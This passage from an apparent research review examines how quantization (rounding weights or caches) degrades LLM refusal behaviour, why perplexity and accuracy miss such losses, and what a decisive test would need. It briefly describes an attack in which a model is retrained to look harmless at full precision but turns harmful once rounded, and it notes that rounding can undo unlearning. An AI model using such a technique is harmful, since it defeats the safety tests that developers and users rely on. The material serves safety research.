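*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which rounding can damage a model. In signal degradation, the model still does roughly the same calculation, but less precisely, so a close alternative can score higher than the right answer. In computation collapse, important parts of the model stop working and the information needed for the answer never reaches the output. The margin model fits the first kind of damage well but explains little about the second.

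The team studied factual recall, such as naming a country's capital, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded by GPTQ. At 4 bits, recall declined moderately, and when the model made a mistake, the correct word was usually still among its top candidates. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero. The correct word typically ranked in the thousands, and the model tended to produce common words such as "the".

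The internal calculations differed too. Many of the model's neurons pass on more or less information depending on whether an internal number, the gate, is positive or negative. At 2 bits, more than 30% of these gates changed sign. Few of the 1% of neurons most active in the original were still among the most active. Both measures stayed much closer to the original at 4 bits.

Zhou and colleagues also copied internal values from the 16-bit model into the rounded ones. In the 4-bit model, restoring the values at the last word of the subject (the country's name, for instance) often recovered the right answer, so the later layers could still use good information. Doing the same in the 2-bit model had almost no effect.

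Simple repairs also worked better at 4 bits than at 2 bits. To recover facts that the original model knew and the 4-bit model got wrong, the team kept a few sensitive weights or layers at higher precision and amplified the output of the model's most confident layer. This recovered 64% to 81% of the lost facts in four models. None of the repairs they tried rescued the 2-bit model without further training.

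A third result confirms that the model's signal was lost at 2 bits, but it is weaker evidence about what destroyed it. The main directions of the error overlapped with those of the original signal by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.3 at 4 bits. This seems to show that the error damages the signal directly, but some of the overlap follows from how the team defined the error, as the rounded signal minus the original. If rounding replaces the signal with something unrelated, subtracting the original automatically puts the original's directions into the error.

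Even the collapse at 2 bits could build up gradually as more layers were rounded. Zhou and colleagues rounded only the earliest layers of Llama to 2 bits and left the rest at 16 bits. On facts that the 4-bit model still got right, accuracy fell to 65% with one layer rounded, 42% with two, 25% with three, 11% with four and 2.5% with six. An operator who compared only the complete 4-bit and 2-bit models would see a sudden drop.

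Broken computation is a plausible explanation for Gemma, whose perplexity also rose sharply with a 2-bit cache. But Zhou and colleagues studied facts and rounded weights, so their results can't show that refusals fail in the same way when the cache is rounded. A collapse of this kind would usually be obvious, so it doesn't explain less noticeable losses such as Mistral-7B's.

### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues added random noise to models' weights and found that several open models stayed about as safe as before while the noise was small, then abruptly became unsafe once it passed a certain size. The paper calls the region in which safety held a "safety basin". On a plot where higher values mean less safe, the region is a flat floor surrounded by steep walls.

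The margin model predicts the basin's flat floor if most refusals have wide margins. With every margin at 4, an error of size 1 flips only 0.003% of decisions, too few for an ordinary test to detect. The model doesn't predict a complete loss of safety outside the basin, because errors that are equally likely to push either way flip at most half of decisions. As with Gemma, a complete loss suggests that large noise breaks the calculation as well as flipping close decisions.

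*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that general ability, mathematics and coding have basins similar to those for safety. Early training creates a basin for basic language ability, and later training creates basins for specific skills, including safe behaviour. Each ability collapses outside its basin.

A safety failure is easy to miss when the basin for refusals is smaller than the basin for general ability. Suppose a model loses its refusals when the noise reaches size 3 and its general ability at size 5. A build with noise of size 4 would still write well but would rarely refuse harmful requests. If both limits were at 5, refusals and fluency would disappear together, and a perplexity check would catch the failure. The loss of safety is equally abrupt in both cases.

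Random noise is an imperfect substitute for rounding because a basin can be wider in some directions than in others. The 2025 study found that models that tolerate random changes well can still deteriorate quickly when someone changes them in the most damaging direction. Ordinary rounding isn't chosen to do the most damage, but it isn't fully random either, so a wide basin doesn't guarantee that every 4-bit build will be safe.

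### How rounding can erase training

Rounding can also undo a change that training made to the weights. Suppose training moves a weight from 0.48 to 0.51. On the evenly spaced 4-bit grid described earlier, the nearest values are 0.467 and 0.600, so both weights round to 0.467 and the change is lost. At 8 bits they round to 0.482 and 0.514, so the change is kept.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) shows that rounding a model's weights can largely undo unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a model forget something, such as private or copyrighted text. Developers usually keep the weight changes small to preserve the model's other abilities. Models trained this way retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit rounding. The researchers explain that many weights in the original and unlearned models round to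 the same values, so the rounded models become nearly identical.

Training that changes weights by only 0.03 may still have an effect after rounding. If weights lie at random positions between grid levels 0.133 apart, a change of 0.03 has a 22.5% chance of moving a weight across the midpoint between two levels. When it does, the rounded weight moves by the whole 0.133, so the average change across many weights is still 0.03. But rounding erases most of the individual changes and enlarges the rest, and the unlearning result suggests that the pattern of changes across weights matters.

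Safety training could be vulnerable for the same reason if it changes the weights only slightly. But most 4-bit models in the audits still refuse about as often as their originals, so rounding doesn't usually erase safety training. A small correction to a model's behaviour made late in training is more likely to disappear than the effects of extensive training, because it changes each weight less.

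Attackers can exploit the differences that rounding erases. Egashira and colleagues (2024), cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, built models that behaved well at full precision and badly once rounded. They first trained a model to misbehave, then retrained its full-precision weights to look harmless while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The full-precision model would pass a safety test, but a user who rounded it would restore the harmful version.

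## Are the sudden drops real or produced by the measurement?

Measurement can make a steady loss of safety look sudden, and it probably exaggerates several of the reported drops. It can't account for the largest ones, such as Gemma-2-9B's loss of refusals with a 2-bit cache. But no published test of refusals under rounding has tried enough levels of rounding to show how sharp those drops are. The study that controlled the size of the rounding error most carefully found a roughly linear response.

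### How a steady change can look sudden

Plotting results against bits can make a gradual change look sudden, because each bit removed more than doubles the gap between rounding levels. This effect can't explain a loss that grows much faster than the gap. Gemma's loss, for example, rose more than a hundredfold when precision fell from 3 to 2 bits.

Testing only whole numbers of bits also hides the shape of the curve. A grid can have any number of values, not only 4, 8 or 16. Grids with seven, six and five values have gaps of 0.333, 0.400 and 0.500, which fall between 0.286 at 3 bits and 0.667 at 2 bits. *SemKV* (2026) tested such in-between grids on a rounded key-value cache, though it measured answer quality, not safety. With a simple quantizer, quality had already fallen at four values (2 bits). A better quantizer caused no detectable loss at four values, but lowered the quality score by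 0.038 at three and by 0.267 at two. The point where quality began to fall therefore depended on the quantizer, and with the better one the drop was spread over more than one step.

Small samples can make a gradual decline look sudden because they miss the small early losses. Suppose a model loses 1%, 3%, 9% and 27% of its refusals at four successive levels of reduction. A test with 20 prompts has an 82% chance of finding no loss at the first level and a 54% chance at the second. A typical result would be zero, zero, two and five lost refusals, which looks like a threshold between the second and third levels even though the true loss rate triples at every step.

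A sudden loss of coherence can also look like a sudden loss of refusals if the judge labels nonsense as compliance. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests in 20% of its coherent replies, and the judge labels 80% of its nonsense replies as compliance. If 1%, 3% and 50% of replies are nonsense at three successive levels of reduction, the measured compliance rates are 20.6%, 21.8% and 50%. The repetitive replies from the 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B probably inflated its compliance rate in this way.

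The measurement may also have produced some of the sharp changes seen with low-precision caches. Xu and colleagues found that Yi-1.5-9B with a 2-bit cache refused 85.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 2.0%, but complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. The judge may have been mislabelling damaged text, as with Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

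Researchers have had much the same argument about sudden gains as models get larger. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and the trend among small models doesn't predict it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

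Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces most such jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability

p^L.

If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the share of five-token answers that are completely right from 3% to 17% to 59%. Both steps raise p by the same amount, but the second raises the share of completely right answers about three times as much as the first.

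Their experiments supported this. On arithmetic problems, the accuracy of GPT-3 models jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. When the team added more test problems, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules that give no partial credit. The team also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

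The same compounding can affect safety tests of agents. An agent that needs ten correct steps finishes 90% of its tasks if it gets 1% of its steps wrong, 74% if it gets 3% wrong, 39% at 9% and 4% at 27%. Compounding doesn't explain why Bielik-11B collapsed at 2 bits in Prejzner's tool-use tests, because that model mostly failed at the first step.

Other yes-or-no rules distort a curve differently. Rath and Maliakkal counted a question as newly biased if any of five runs gave a stereotyped answer. If the runs are independent, a 1% chance of a stereotyped answer per run becomes a 4.9% chance that the question is counted, and a 5% chance becomes 22.6%. The rule magnifies small changes and compresses large ones, which makes the early part of a curve steeper.

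Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can be the wrong measure. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that some of the curves look smooth partly because the vertical axis is logarithmic. A similar objection applies to refusals, since a model that nearly refused has still given the user harmful instructions. A smooth hidden score helps an operator only if it predicts when the visible behaviour will change.

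The two sides also disagree about how steep a jump must be to count as sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total change by the size of a typical step and set a cut-off of 100, which Berti and colleagues consider too strict. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four model sizes score only 8.5. By the same formula, Gemma's refusal losses with 16-, 4-, 3- and 2-bit caches score about 150, while the 8- to 2-bit AWQ results that Chen and colleagues reported for Llama-2 score about 3. But the formula doesn't account for how far apart the tested settings are, so a high score could mean either a sudden drop or a large gap between measurements.

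Later studies found thresholds even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' results during training with their average prediction error on the training text. On four exam and maths benchmarks, the models did no better than guessing until this error fell to about 2.2. The study also used a continuous score on two of the exams, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer. This probability started to rise at the same point, but it rose gradually rather than jumping.

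Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined parts of both explanations in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting point. Near the size where an ability appeared, the models split into those that had learned it and those that hadn't, with few in between. As models grew, the share that had learned it rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on which group each model fell into.

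The team saw the same split in 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose last layers they had reset before further training. The split remained when they used a continuous error score, so the yes-or-no scoring hadn't created it. The population as a whole did change abruptly once, at a minimum model size. Below that size, none of the models could learn the task, and just above it the two groups appeared at once.

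To look for the cause inside the models, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved versions, at a different time in each run. Copying the newly learned attention patterns into the earlier version reproduced most of the improvement.

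A probability can itself exaggerate a jump, because it barely changes near 0 and 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of a right and a wrong answer. If they rise steadily from −6 to 6, the probability of a right answer stays below 2% for the first sixth of the way, then climbs to 98% over the middle two thirds. Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence that a jump can be real. On small artificial tasks, they found that the prediction error, already a logarithmic score, stayed level for long periods and then fell sharply.

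The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. Scoring clearly creates some of them, but the studies of training runs make it unlikely that it creates them all.

The evidence also comes from training, where a model can learn a new procedure. Rounding can't add a procedure, but it could break one the model already has. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues that looked for such breaks in compressed models. General ability held up until it collapsed when pruning removed about 55% to 65% of scattered weights or rounding went below 3 bits, though a 70-billion-parameter model kept most of its exam accuracy even at 2 bits. These thresholds are for ability, and refusals could fail earlier or later.

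Two compressed builds of a model with equally large rounding errors can behave differently, just as two training runs with different seeds can. A chart with one build at each precision might therefore show a drop simply because one build happened to be worse than is typical at its precision.

### Scaling one rounding error up and down

Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* tested this possibility in November 2026 on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each quantized build received the same prompts as its 16-bit original, and Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them. In the forced-start setting, the reply had already begun to comply, and Kaya measured how often the model continued into harmful content. In the free-start setting, the model received a jailbreak prompt and generated its own opening.

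Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on the models' predictions, but in the forced start the judge's label still changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5, 10.1% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3. The changes nearly cancelled out, leaving net shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none significant. Running the same 16-bit weights twice with random sampling changed even more labels, 15.1% for Qwen2.5 and 18.9% for Llama. A changed label is therefore weak evidence that rounding had an effect.

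At 4 bits, two models shifted in opposite directions. Qwen2.5 continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts in the forced start, up from 18.0%. Llama fulfilled 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts in the free start, down from 45.0%. Qwen3 showed no significant shift in either setting.

Llama's 4-bit build also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 percentage points, so it was not simply safer. Kaya hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

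Qwen3's results show how small samples and picking out the most striking result can exaggerate a drop in safety. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's difference also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained clear.

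To find out whether the shifts came from the size of the error or its pattern, Kaya made artificial versions of it. Let W be the original weights and E the error that 4-bit rounding adds. The real build then has weights W + E, and other builds have weights

W + a × E,

where a sets the dose. A value of 0.5 halves the error, 2 doubles it, and −1 reverses it, so that every weight that rounding would have raised falls by the same amount. Three more builds shuffled the errors within small groups of weights, and another three replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same size.

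On average, the shuffled and random builds hardly shifted, by +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama. If any error of that size were enough, they should have shifted in the same direction as the real build. But individual builds varied widely. Llama's compliance fell by 7.3 points with one shuffled error and rose by 6.5 with one Gaussian error.

Changing the amount of the real error gave these results. Perplexity was calculated on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts, using the log probabilities that Kaya lists.

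| Dose of the 4-bit error | Qwen2.5-3B, change in harmful continuations | Perplexity rise | Llama-3.2-3B, change in jailbreak prompts fulfilled | Perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −3.0 points | 14% | +3.7 points | 6% |
| Half | +2.7 | 3% | −5.8 | 0.5% |
| Full | +4.8 | 15% | −10.7 | 4% |
| Double | +10.7 | 135% | −17.8 | 25% |

(The full-dose figures come from a 16-bit copy with the error added, so they differ slightly from those for the real 4-bit builds.)

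Neither model shows a threshold. Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points over the first half dose, 4.9 over the next half and 7.1 over the whole dose after that, so the decline slowed slightly as the dose increased. Qwen2.5's changes were close to proportional to the dose throughout. Each figure is uncertain by about 3 to 5 points, which is enough to hide a moderate bend in either curve but not a collapse.

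Llama at half dose is a clear example of a change that was hard to notice but not abrupt. Its average log probability per token worsened by only 0.005, or 0.5% in perplexity, which an ordinary check would probably miss. Yet its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. In this case the model refused more, but a similar change towards compliance would be just as hard to notice.

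The margin model treats scattering decisions and pushing them in one direction as different effects, and reversing the error separates them. Scatter should cause the same net shift when the error is reversed, because the decisions scatter just as widely, while a push should change direction. Half the difference between the real and reversed shifts therefore estimates the push, and half their sum estimates the rest. The push was −7.0 points and the rest −3.3 for Llama's real 4-bit build, compared with +4.6 and +1.6 for Qwen2.5's. Most of each shift therefore depended on the direction of that particular error.

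The number of bits is a poor measure of how much quantization affects a model's safety, because the method also matters. Five builds of Llama with between 4.25 and 5.00 bits per weight changed its compliance with jailbreak prompts by −16.0, −10.3, −5.2, +1.0 and +2.5 points, depending on the method. A study that used one method at 4 bits and another at 3 could find a sudden drop, or miss one, just because the method had changed.

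All three models are small, and Kaya scaled the rounding error in only two of them. On an evenly spaced grid, doubling the 4-bit error makes it about as large as the error from 3-bit rounding. The gap between grid points is five times as wide at 2 bits as at 4, so the experiment did not reach the range in which Gemma's refusals collapsed. A doubled 4-bit error also has a different pattern from the error of real 3-bit rounding, and Kaya changed the weights, not the cache.

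The size of the shifts also depends on who labels the replies. Kaya stopped each reply after 128 tokens, which cut off many before it was clear whether the model would comply. For Qwen2.5's real 4-bit build, harmful continuations rose 6.2 points by the automatic judge's labels and 19.4 points by Kaya's own (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Only the judge scored the scaled builds, so the true slope may be steeper.

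### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would apply one rounding method to one model at a dozen or more levels of error, most of them close to the suspected drop, and plot the results against the measured size of the error. For Gemma's cache, the test would include grids with seven, six and five values. Scaling the error, as Kaya did, could add even finer steps, but the test should also include real formats because nobody runs a model with scaled error in practice.

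The test would record a continuous score alongside the refusal rate. The log-odds of refusing rather than complying are a good candidate because they don't flatten out near 0 and 1 as a probability does. The score has to reflect the probability of complying as well as the probability of refusing. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice results are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability the wrong options receive.

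Scoring only the first token would work for some models but not others. When Xu and colleagues rounded the cache, Qwen-2.5-7B's replies always diverged from the originals at the first token, but Mistral-7B's diverged anywhere from the first token to the 31st. A better score would compare the probabilities of several complete refusals and several complete compliant openings.

Researchers would also have to check that the score tracks behaviour. Kaya tried one continuous measure, how far the model's internal state moved along a direction associated with refusal. In Qwen2.5, the state moved further as the dose increased, but several other builds moved it nearly as far without making the model more compliant. In Llama, the doubled error moved the state the opposite way from the full error, even though refusals continued to increase.

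A model's output can also change abruptly while its internal information declines gradually. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) reports that scores on tests of the information inside a model fell early as its cache shrank, while its answers held up until about 90% compression and then failed. The paper interprets this as a sign of a transition, with the model able to answer as long as one route to the relevant information remains. But a steady loss of information could produce the same pattern if the answer changes only once too little is left.

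Judges would need a separate label for incoherent replies. Dropping those replies would leave a different set of prompts at each dose, perhaps only the easiest ones. A better method is to compare the prompts to which both builds reply coherently, and to report how many remain. If few remain, the test can no longer measure refusal at that dose.

Testing each dose would require several builds made with different calibration samples, or several versions of the error, and repeated runs if the model samples its replies. It would also require hundreds of prompts. Near a 50% refusal rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 points either way with 100 prompts and about 4 with 500.

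The final step is to compare a smooth curve with a broken one. A simple smooth curve for the refusal rate R at dose d, in a model that refuses nearly everything at first, is

R(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − d₀))),

where d₀ is the dose at which half the refusals are gone and k sets the steepness. The rate falls from 90% to 10% over a range of 4.39/k. With k = 10, that range is 0.44 units of gap, wider than the whole distance between 3 and 2 bits. With k = 100, it is 0.044, which most people would call a cliff. Reporting this width says more than declaring that a drop is or isn't sudden.

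On this smooth curve, the log-odds of refusal fall in a straight line. A broken curve lets them fall slowly up to some dose and faster beyond it. The broken curve has two extra settings, so it will always fit the doses used to draw it at least as well as the smooth one. A fair comparison fits both curves to every other dose and checks which better predicts the remaining doses. If the broken curve predicts better, and the break falls in the same place across builds, the threshold is real. Prediction matters because a researcher can find a convincing turning point in almost any finished curve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers identified nearly all warning signs of sudden changes during training only after the changes had happened.

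The continuous score would then help explain the drop. If the refusal rate drops suddenly while the average log-odds on individual prompts decline steadily, many prompts had similar margins and crossed zero at about the same dose. If the log-odds also change abruptly at that dose, something in the model's calculation has probably failed.

### How close the existing studies come

No study of refusals meets all these conditions. Kaya controlled the size and pattern of the error best, but tested only three doses above zero and used yes-or-no labels. Khan and Tiwari's method comes closest. They tested five precisions and measured a continuous margin for every decision, but their model chose among fixed options and didn't refuse requests. Rath and Maliakkal repeated every test with five seeds, but measured stereotypes at only four reduced precisions. Peng, Chen and colleagues varied the size of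 the damage directly and saw safety fall abruptly, but they used random noise, and Kaya's controls show that such noise doesn't imitate real rounding well.

Xu and colleagues have the strongest evidence of a sudden drop. They kept the rounding method the same, measured the error in the cache and tested 520 requests, so neither plotting against bits nor a small sample can explain Gemma's drop. But incoherent replies might explain part of it, and the range between 3 and 2 bits remains unmeasured.

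Another of their experiments used finer steps. They rounded the cache of the first layer to 3 bits, then the caches of the first two layers, and so on, leaving the other layers at 16 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 68.8% of its refusals with one layer rounded, and rounding more layers made little difference. Yi-1.5-9B's losses built up gradually and reached 73.5% after ten layers. The same kind of damage can therefore cause a sudden drop in one model and a gradual decline in another. Adding caches with seven, six and five rounding values to the existing test would show which pattern Gemma's collapse resembles.

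## Why do perplexity and accuracy miss safety failures?

Perplexity and accuracy each average over thousands of predictions or answers, which can hide a large change in a few important tokens or let opposite changes cancel out. A model can therefore stop refusing many harmful requests while its score barely moves. The test text also rarely contains requests a model should refuse, and developers tune many quantizers on the same kind of text. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, though a very bad one does show that it is broken.

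### A few decisive tokens in a long average

Suppose one token in a 200-token reply decides whether the reply is a refusal. Rounding raises the model's prediction error on that token by 5 nats (the unit of error when logarithms are natural), which cuts the token's probability by a factor of about 148, for example from 0.90 to 0.006. The average error per token rises by 5/200 = 0.025 nats, so perplexity is multiplied by e^0.025, an increase of about 2.5%.

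Much smaller changes can also make a model comply instead of refusing. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the remaining probability goes to complying, a model with greedy decoding switches from refusing to complying. The loss on the refusal token rises by 0.41 nats, which increases perplexity over the 200 tokens by only 0.2%.

Both examples assume that the reference text contains a refusal. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which has no user requests to refuse. The average therefore leaves out the token that decides whether the model refuses, and perplexity rises only if the same rounding also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

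*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that perplexity can miss the loss of a narrow ability, in this case one unrelated to safety. When rounded to about 2 bits, some small models could still write rare words but could no longer define them. Their definition scores dropped sharply at that precision, while their perplexity rose along the same smooth curve as in models that kept the ability. Perplexity is an average dominated by common words, so it tracked the general damage but didn't reveal which models had lost the definitions.

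Rounding also harms a model's performance on some texts much more than on others. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this harm on 10,000 web documents in four models. Different 3-bit and 4-bit methods mostly had trouble with the same documents (the average correlation between methods was 0.82), so switching to another quantizer may not help with those inputs. The worst-affected documents covered many topics and weren't especially obscure, so it would be hard to guess in advance which texts to check.

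Measures that compare two models token by token can also mislead when averaged. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted how often the most probable next token changed in 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. Reports usually give the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. For small disturbances, doubling the disturbance roughly doubles the number of changed tokens but quadruples the KL divergence, so a few badly disturbed predictions can dominate the average.

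Two texts can have the same average divergence but different numbers of changed tokens. Suppose each text has 100 tokens. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.01. In the second, one token has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none. Both average 0.01, but by Felicio's conversion about five tokens would change in the first text, while at most one can change in the second. In the real data, the same average divergence meant about twice as many changed tokens on Wikipedia text as on school maths, where a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence.

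KL divergence ranked builds of one model on one text almost perfectly by the number of changed tokens. Across different models and texts, it gave the better score to the build with more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, did so in 1.3%.

Even an exact count of changed tokens doesn't show whether the changes matter. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B changed nearly the same share of tokens on maths problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

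### Changes that cancel out

Accuracy can stay level while many answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as Dutta and colleagues and the reward-model tests showed. Perplexity can hide changes in a similar way because the loss on a token can fall as well as rise. If the loss rises by 5 nats on one token and falls by 0.025 nats on each of 200 others, the total stays the same. KL divergence and total variation avoid this problem because neither can be negative for any token.

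A refusal rate can also hide flips in individual responses. When Xu and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B a 3-bit cache, its refusal rate on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench fell only from 37.5% to 35.9%, a net loss of five refusals. But the published percentages imply that the model stopped refusing 40 of the 120 requests it had originally refused and started refusing 35 others.

Accuracy on a general exam could stay level after rounding, because most exams leave a model with plenty of wrong answers that rounding might correct, offsetting the right answers it loses. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests has almost no compliant replies to turn into refusals, so any large loss of refusals will show up in its refusal rate.

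### Quantizers tuned on ordinary text

Many quantizers choose rounded weights that reproduce a layer's original output on sample text. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, give the quantity that such methods minimise as

‖XWᵀ − XŴᵀ‖,

where X is the layer's input on the sample text, W the original weights and Ŵ the rounded ones. The size of an input therefore determines how much an error in its weight counts.

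Suppose a layer has two inputs, of sizes 10 and 0.1 on the sample text. An error of 0.01 in the first weight changes the output by 0.1, while an error of 0.5 in the second changes it by only 0.05, so the quantizer would be more likely to leave the second error in place. If a harmful request then raised the second input to 10, that error of 0.5 would change the output by 5.

GPTQ usually takes its calibration sample from C4, a collection of web pages that Wanda also used for calibration. Felicio calibrated four methods on 128 passages of WikiText-2, which researchers also use to measure perplexity. (Two of the study's test texts came from the same source, so Felicio repeated the comparison using C4 and got similar results.) When the calibration and test texts are similar, the quantizer has already reduced the kind of error that the test measures, so a good score is weaker evidence of how the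 model handles other inputs.

In Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, plain 4-bit rounding raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B by 15%, measured on the original model's replies to harmless prompts, while AWQ raised it by only 8%. AWQ's calibration limited the damage to ordinary text, but both versions showed the same shift towards continuing harmful replies.

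That result comes from one model, and AWQ did avoid the shift that plain rounding caused in Llama-3.2-3B. Chhabra and Khalili's pruning experiments changed only the sample text, so they are more direct evidence that the choice of text matters.

### A relation that differs between models

Safety doesn't always fall by a predictable amount as quality falls, so quality is an unreliable proxy for it. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding raised perplexity in both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B but made one more compliant and the other less. Pooling results across models can hide such a difference. Suppose that for each point of quality lost, refusals fall by three points in one model and rise by three points in another. With equal numbers of builds from each model, the pooled data would show no relation between quality and refusals. With more builds from the first model, refusals would appear to fall with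 quality, which is wrong for the second model.

Kadadekar looked for a stable relation between quality and safety across 51 builds of six models from four families, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. These included seven levels of GGUF precision and eleven 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. Each build received 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. Kadadekar then calculated the correlation within each model for 36 pairs, each made up of one quality measure and one safety measure. Every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others.

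This result shows that these quality measures have no strong, consistent relation to safety, but not that the relation truly reverses between models. If quality and safety were completely unrelated, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six correlations for a pair would have the same sign only once in 32 times. Chance alone would therefore produce mixed signs in about 35 of the 36 pairs. The pairs also overlap, because the quality measures resemble one another, so all 36 could easily have mixed signs by chance.

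### The builds with hidden losses

Kadadekar's more useful evidence is a list of builds that would have passed a quality check. Nine met the "hidden-danger" rule, with quality down by no more than 2 points and refusal down by at least 10. A tenth narrowly missed the quality limit. Quality here is BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a reply is to a reference text.

| Model | Build | Change in text similarity | Change in refusal rate | Net refusals lost |
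|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.49 | −68.18 | 150 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4 bits | +8.27 | −61.82 | 136 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.21 | −55.45 | 122 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.83 | −22.73 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.00 | −20.91 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4 bits | −1.46 | −15.91 | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, "3-bit" | +0.98 | −13.64 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.26 | −12.27 | 27 |
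| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, "2-bit" | +2.39 | −12.27 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | GGUF, "2-bit" | −2.12 | −11.36 | 25 |

The last column is an inference, because the paper doesn't say how many of its 468 safety prompts, which also cover truthfulness and bias, count towards the refusal rate. Every change in the table is a whole multiple of 1/220, which implies 220 refusal prompts. With that many prompts, even the smaller losses are unlikely to be due to chance. A net loss of 27 refusals would not be statistically significant only if more than about 190 of the 220 decisions had switched between refusing and complying.

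Rounding shouldn't make replies much closer to a reference text, so something other than rounding may explain the rises of more than 8 points in text similarity. AWQ and GPTQ round weights differently but produced almost the same rise in Llama-3.2-1B, which suggests a shared cause, possibly software. The GGUF builds ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other programs. The baselines appear to have been GGUF builds too, so each AWQ or GPTQ result may combine the effect of rounding with that of different software or prompt formatting. For instance, a missing chat template could make replies both plainer and less likely to be refusals.

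The cleanest evidence therefore comes from the GGUF builds, which ran in the same software as their apparent baselines. Only two of the 34 rounded GGUF builds met the rule, both below 4 bits, with losses of 12 to 14 points. They still show that a model can have a real loss of refusals while text similarity stays stable. The losses of 55 to 68 points need to be measured again with the original and rounded models running in the same program.

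Refusal was also hard to measure. The losses in the table appear to have been measured by phrase matching, because the largest loss that an AI judge found in any GPTQ build was 51.4 points, compared with 68.2 in the table. For one 4-bit build of Mistral-7B, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65.45 points apart. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and didn't move any of the ten builds to a different category. Errors by the first judge are therefore a less likely explanation, but differences in software are still possible because both judges read the same replies.

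The rule also ignores any rise in similarity. If an operator investigated every change of more than 2 points in either direction, they would flag four of the nine hidden-danger builds, including the three with the largest refusal losses. The other five would still pass, despite refusal losses of 12 to 23 points.

The three main quality measures in these results were a count of matching word sequences, a coherence score based on sentence meaning, and BERTScore, so the results don't directly test perplexity or exam accuracy. Kadadekar's argument extends to perplexity only by analogy, though the cache experiments by Xu and colleagues provide separate evidence about perplexity.

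### The refusal-template index

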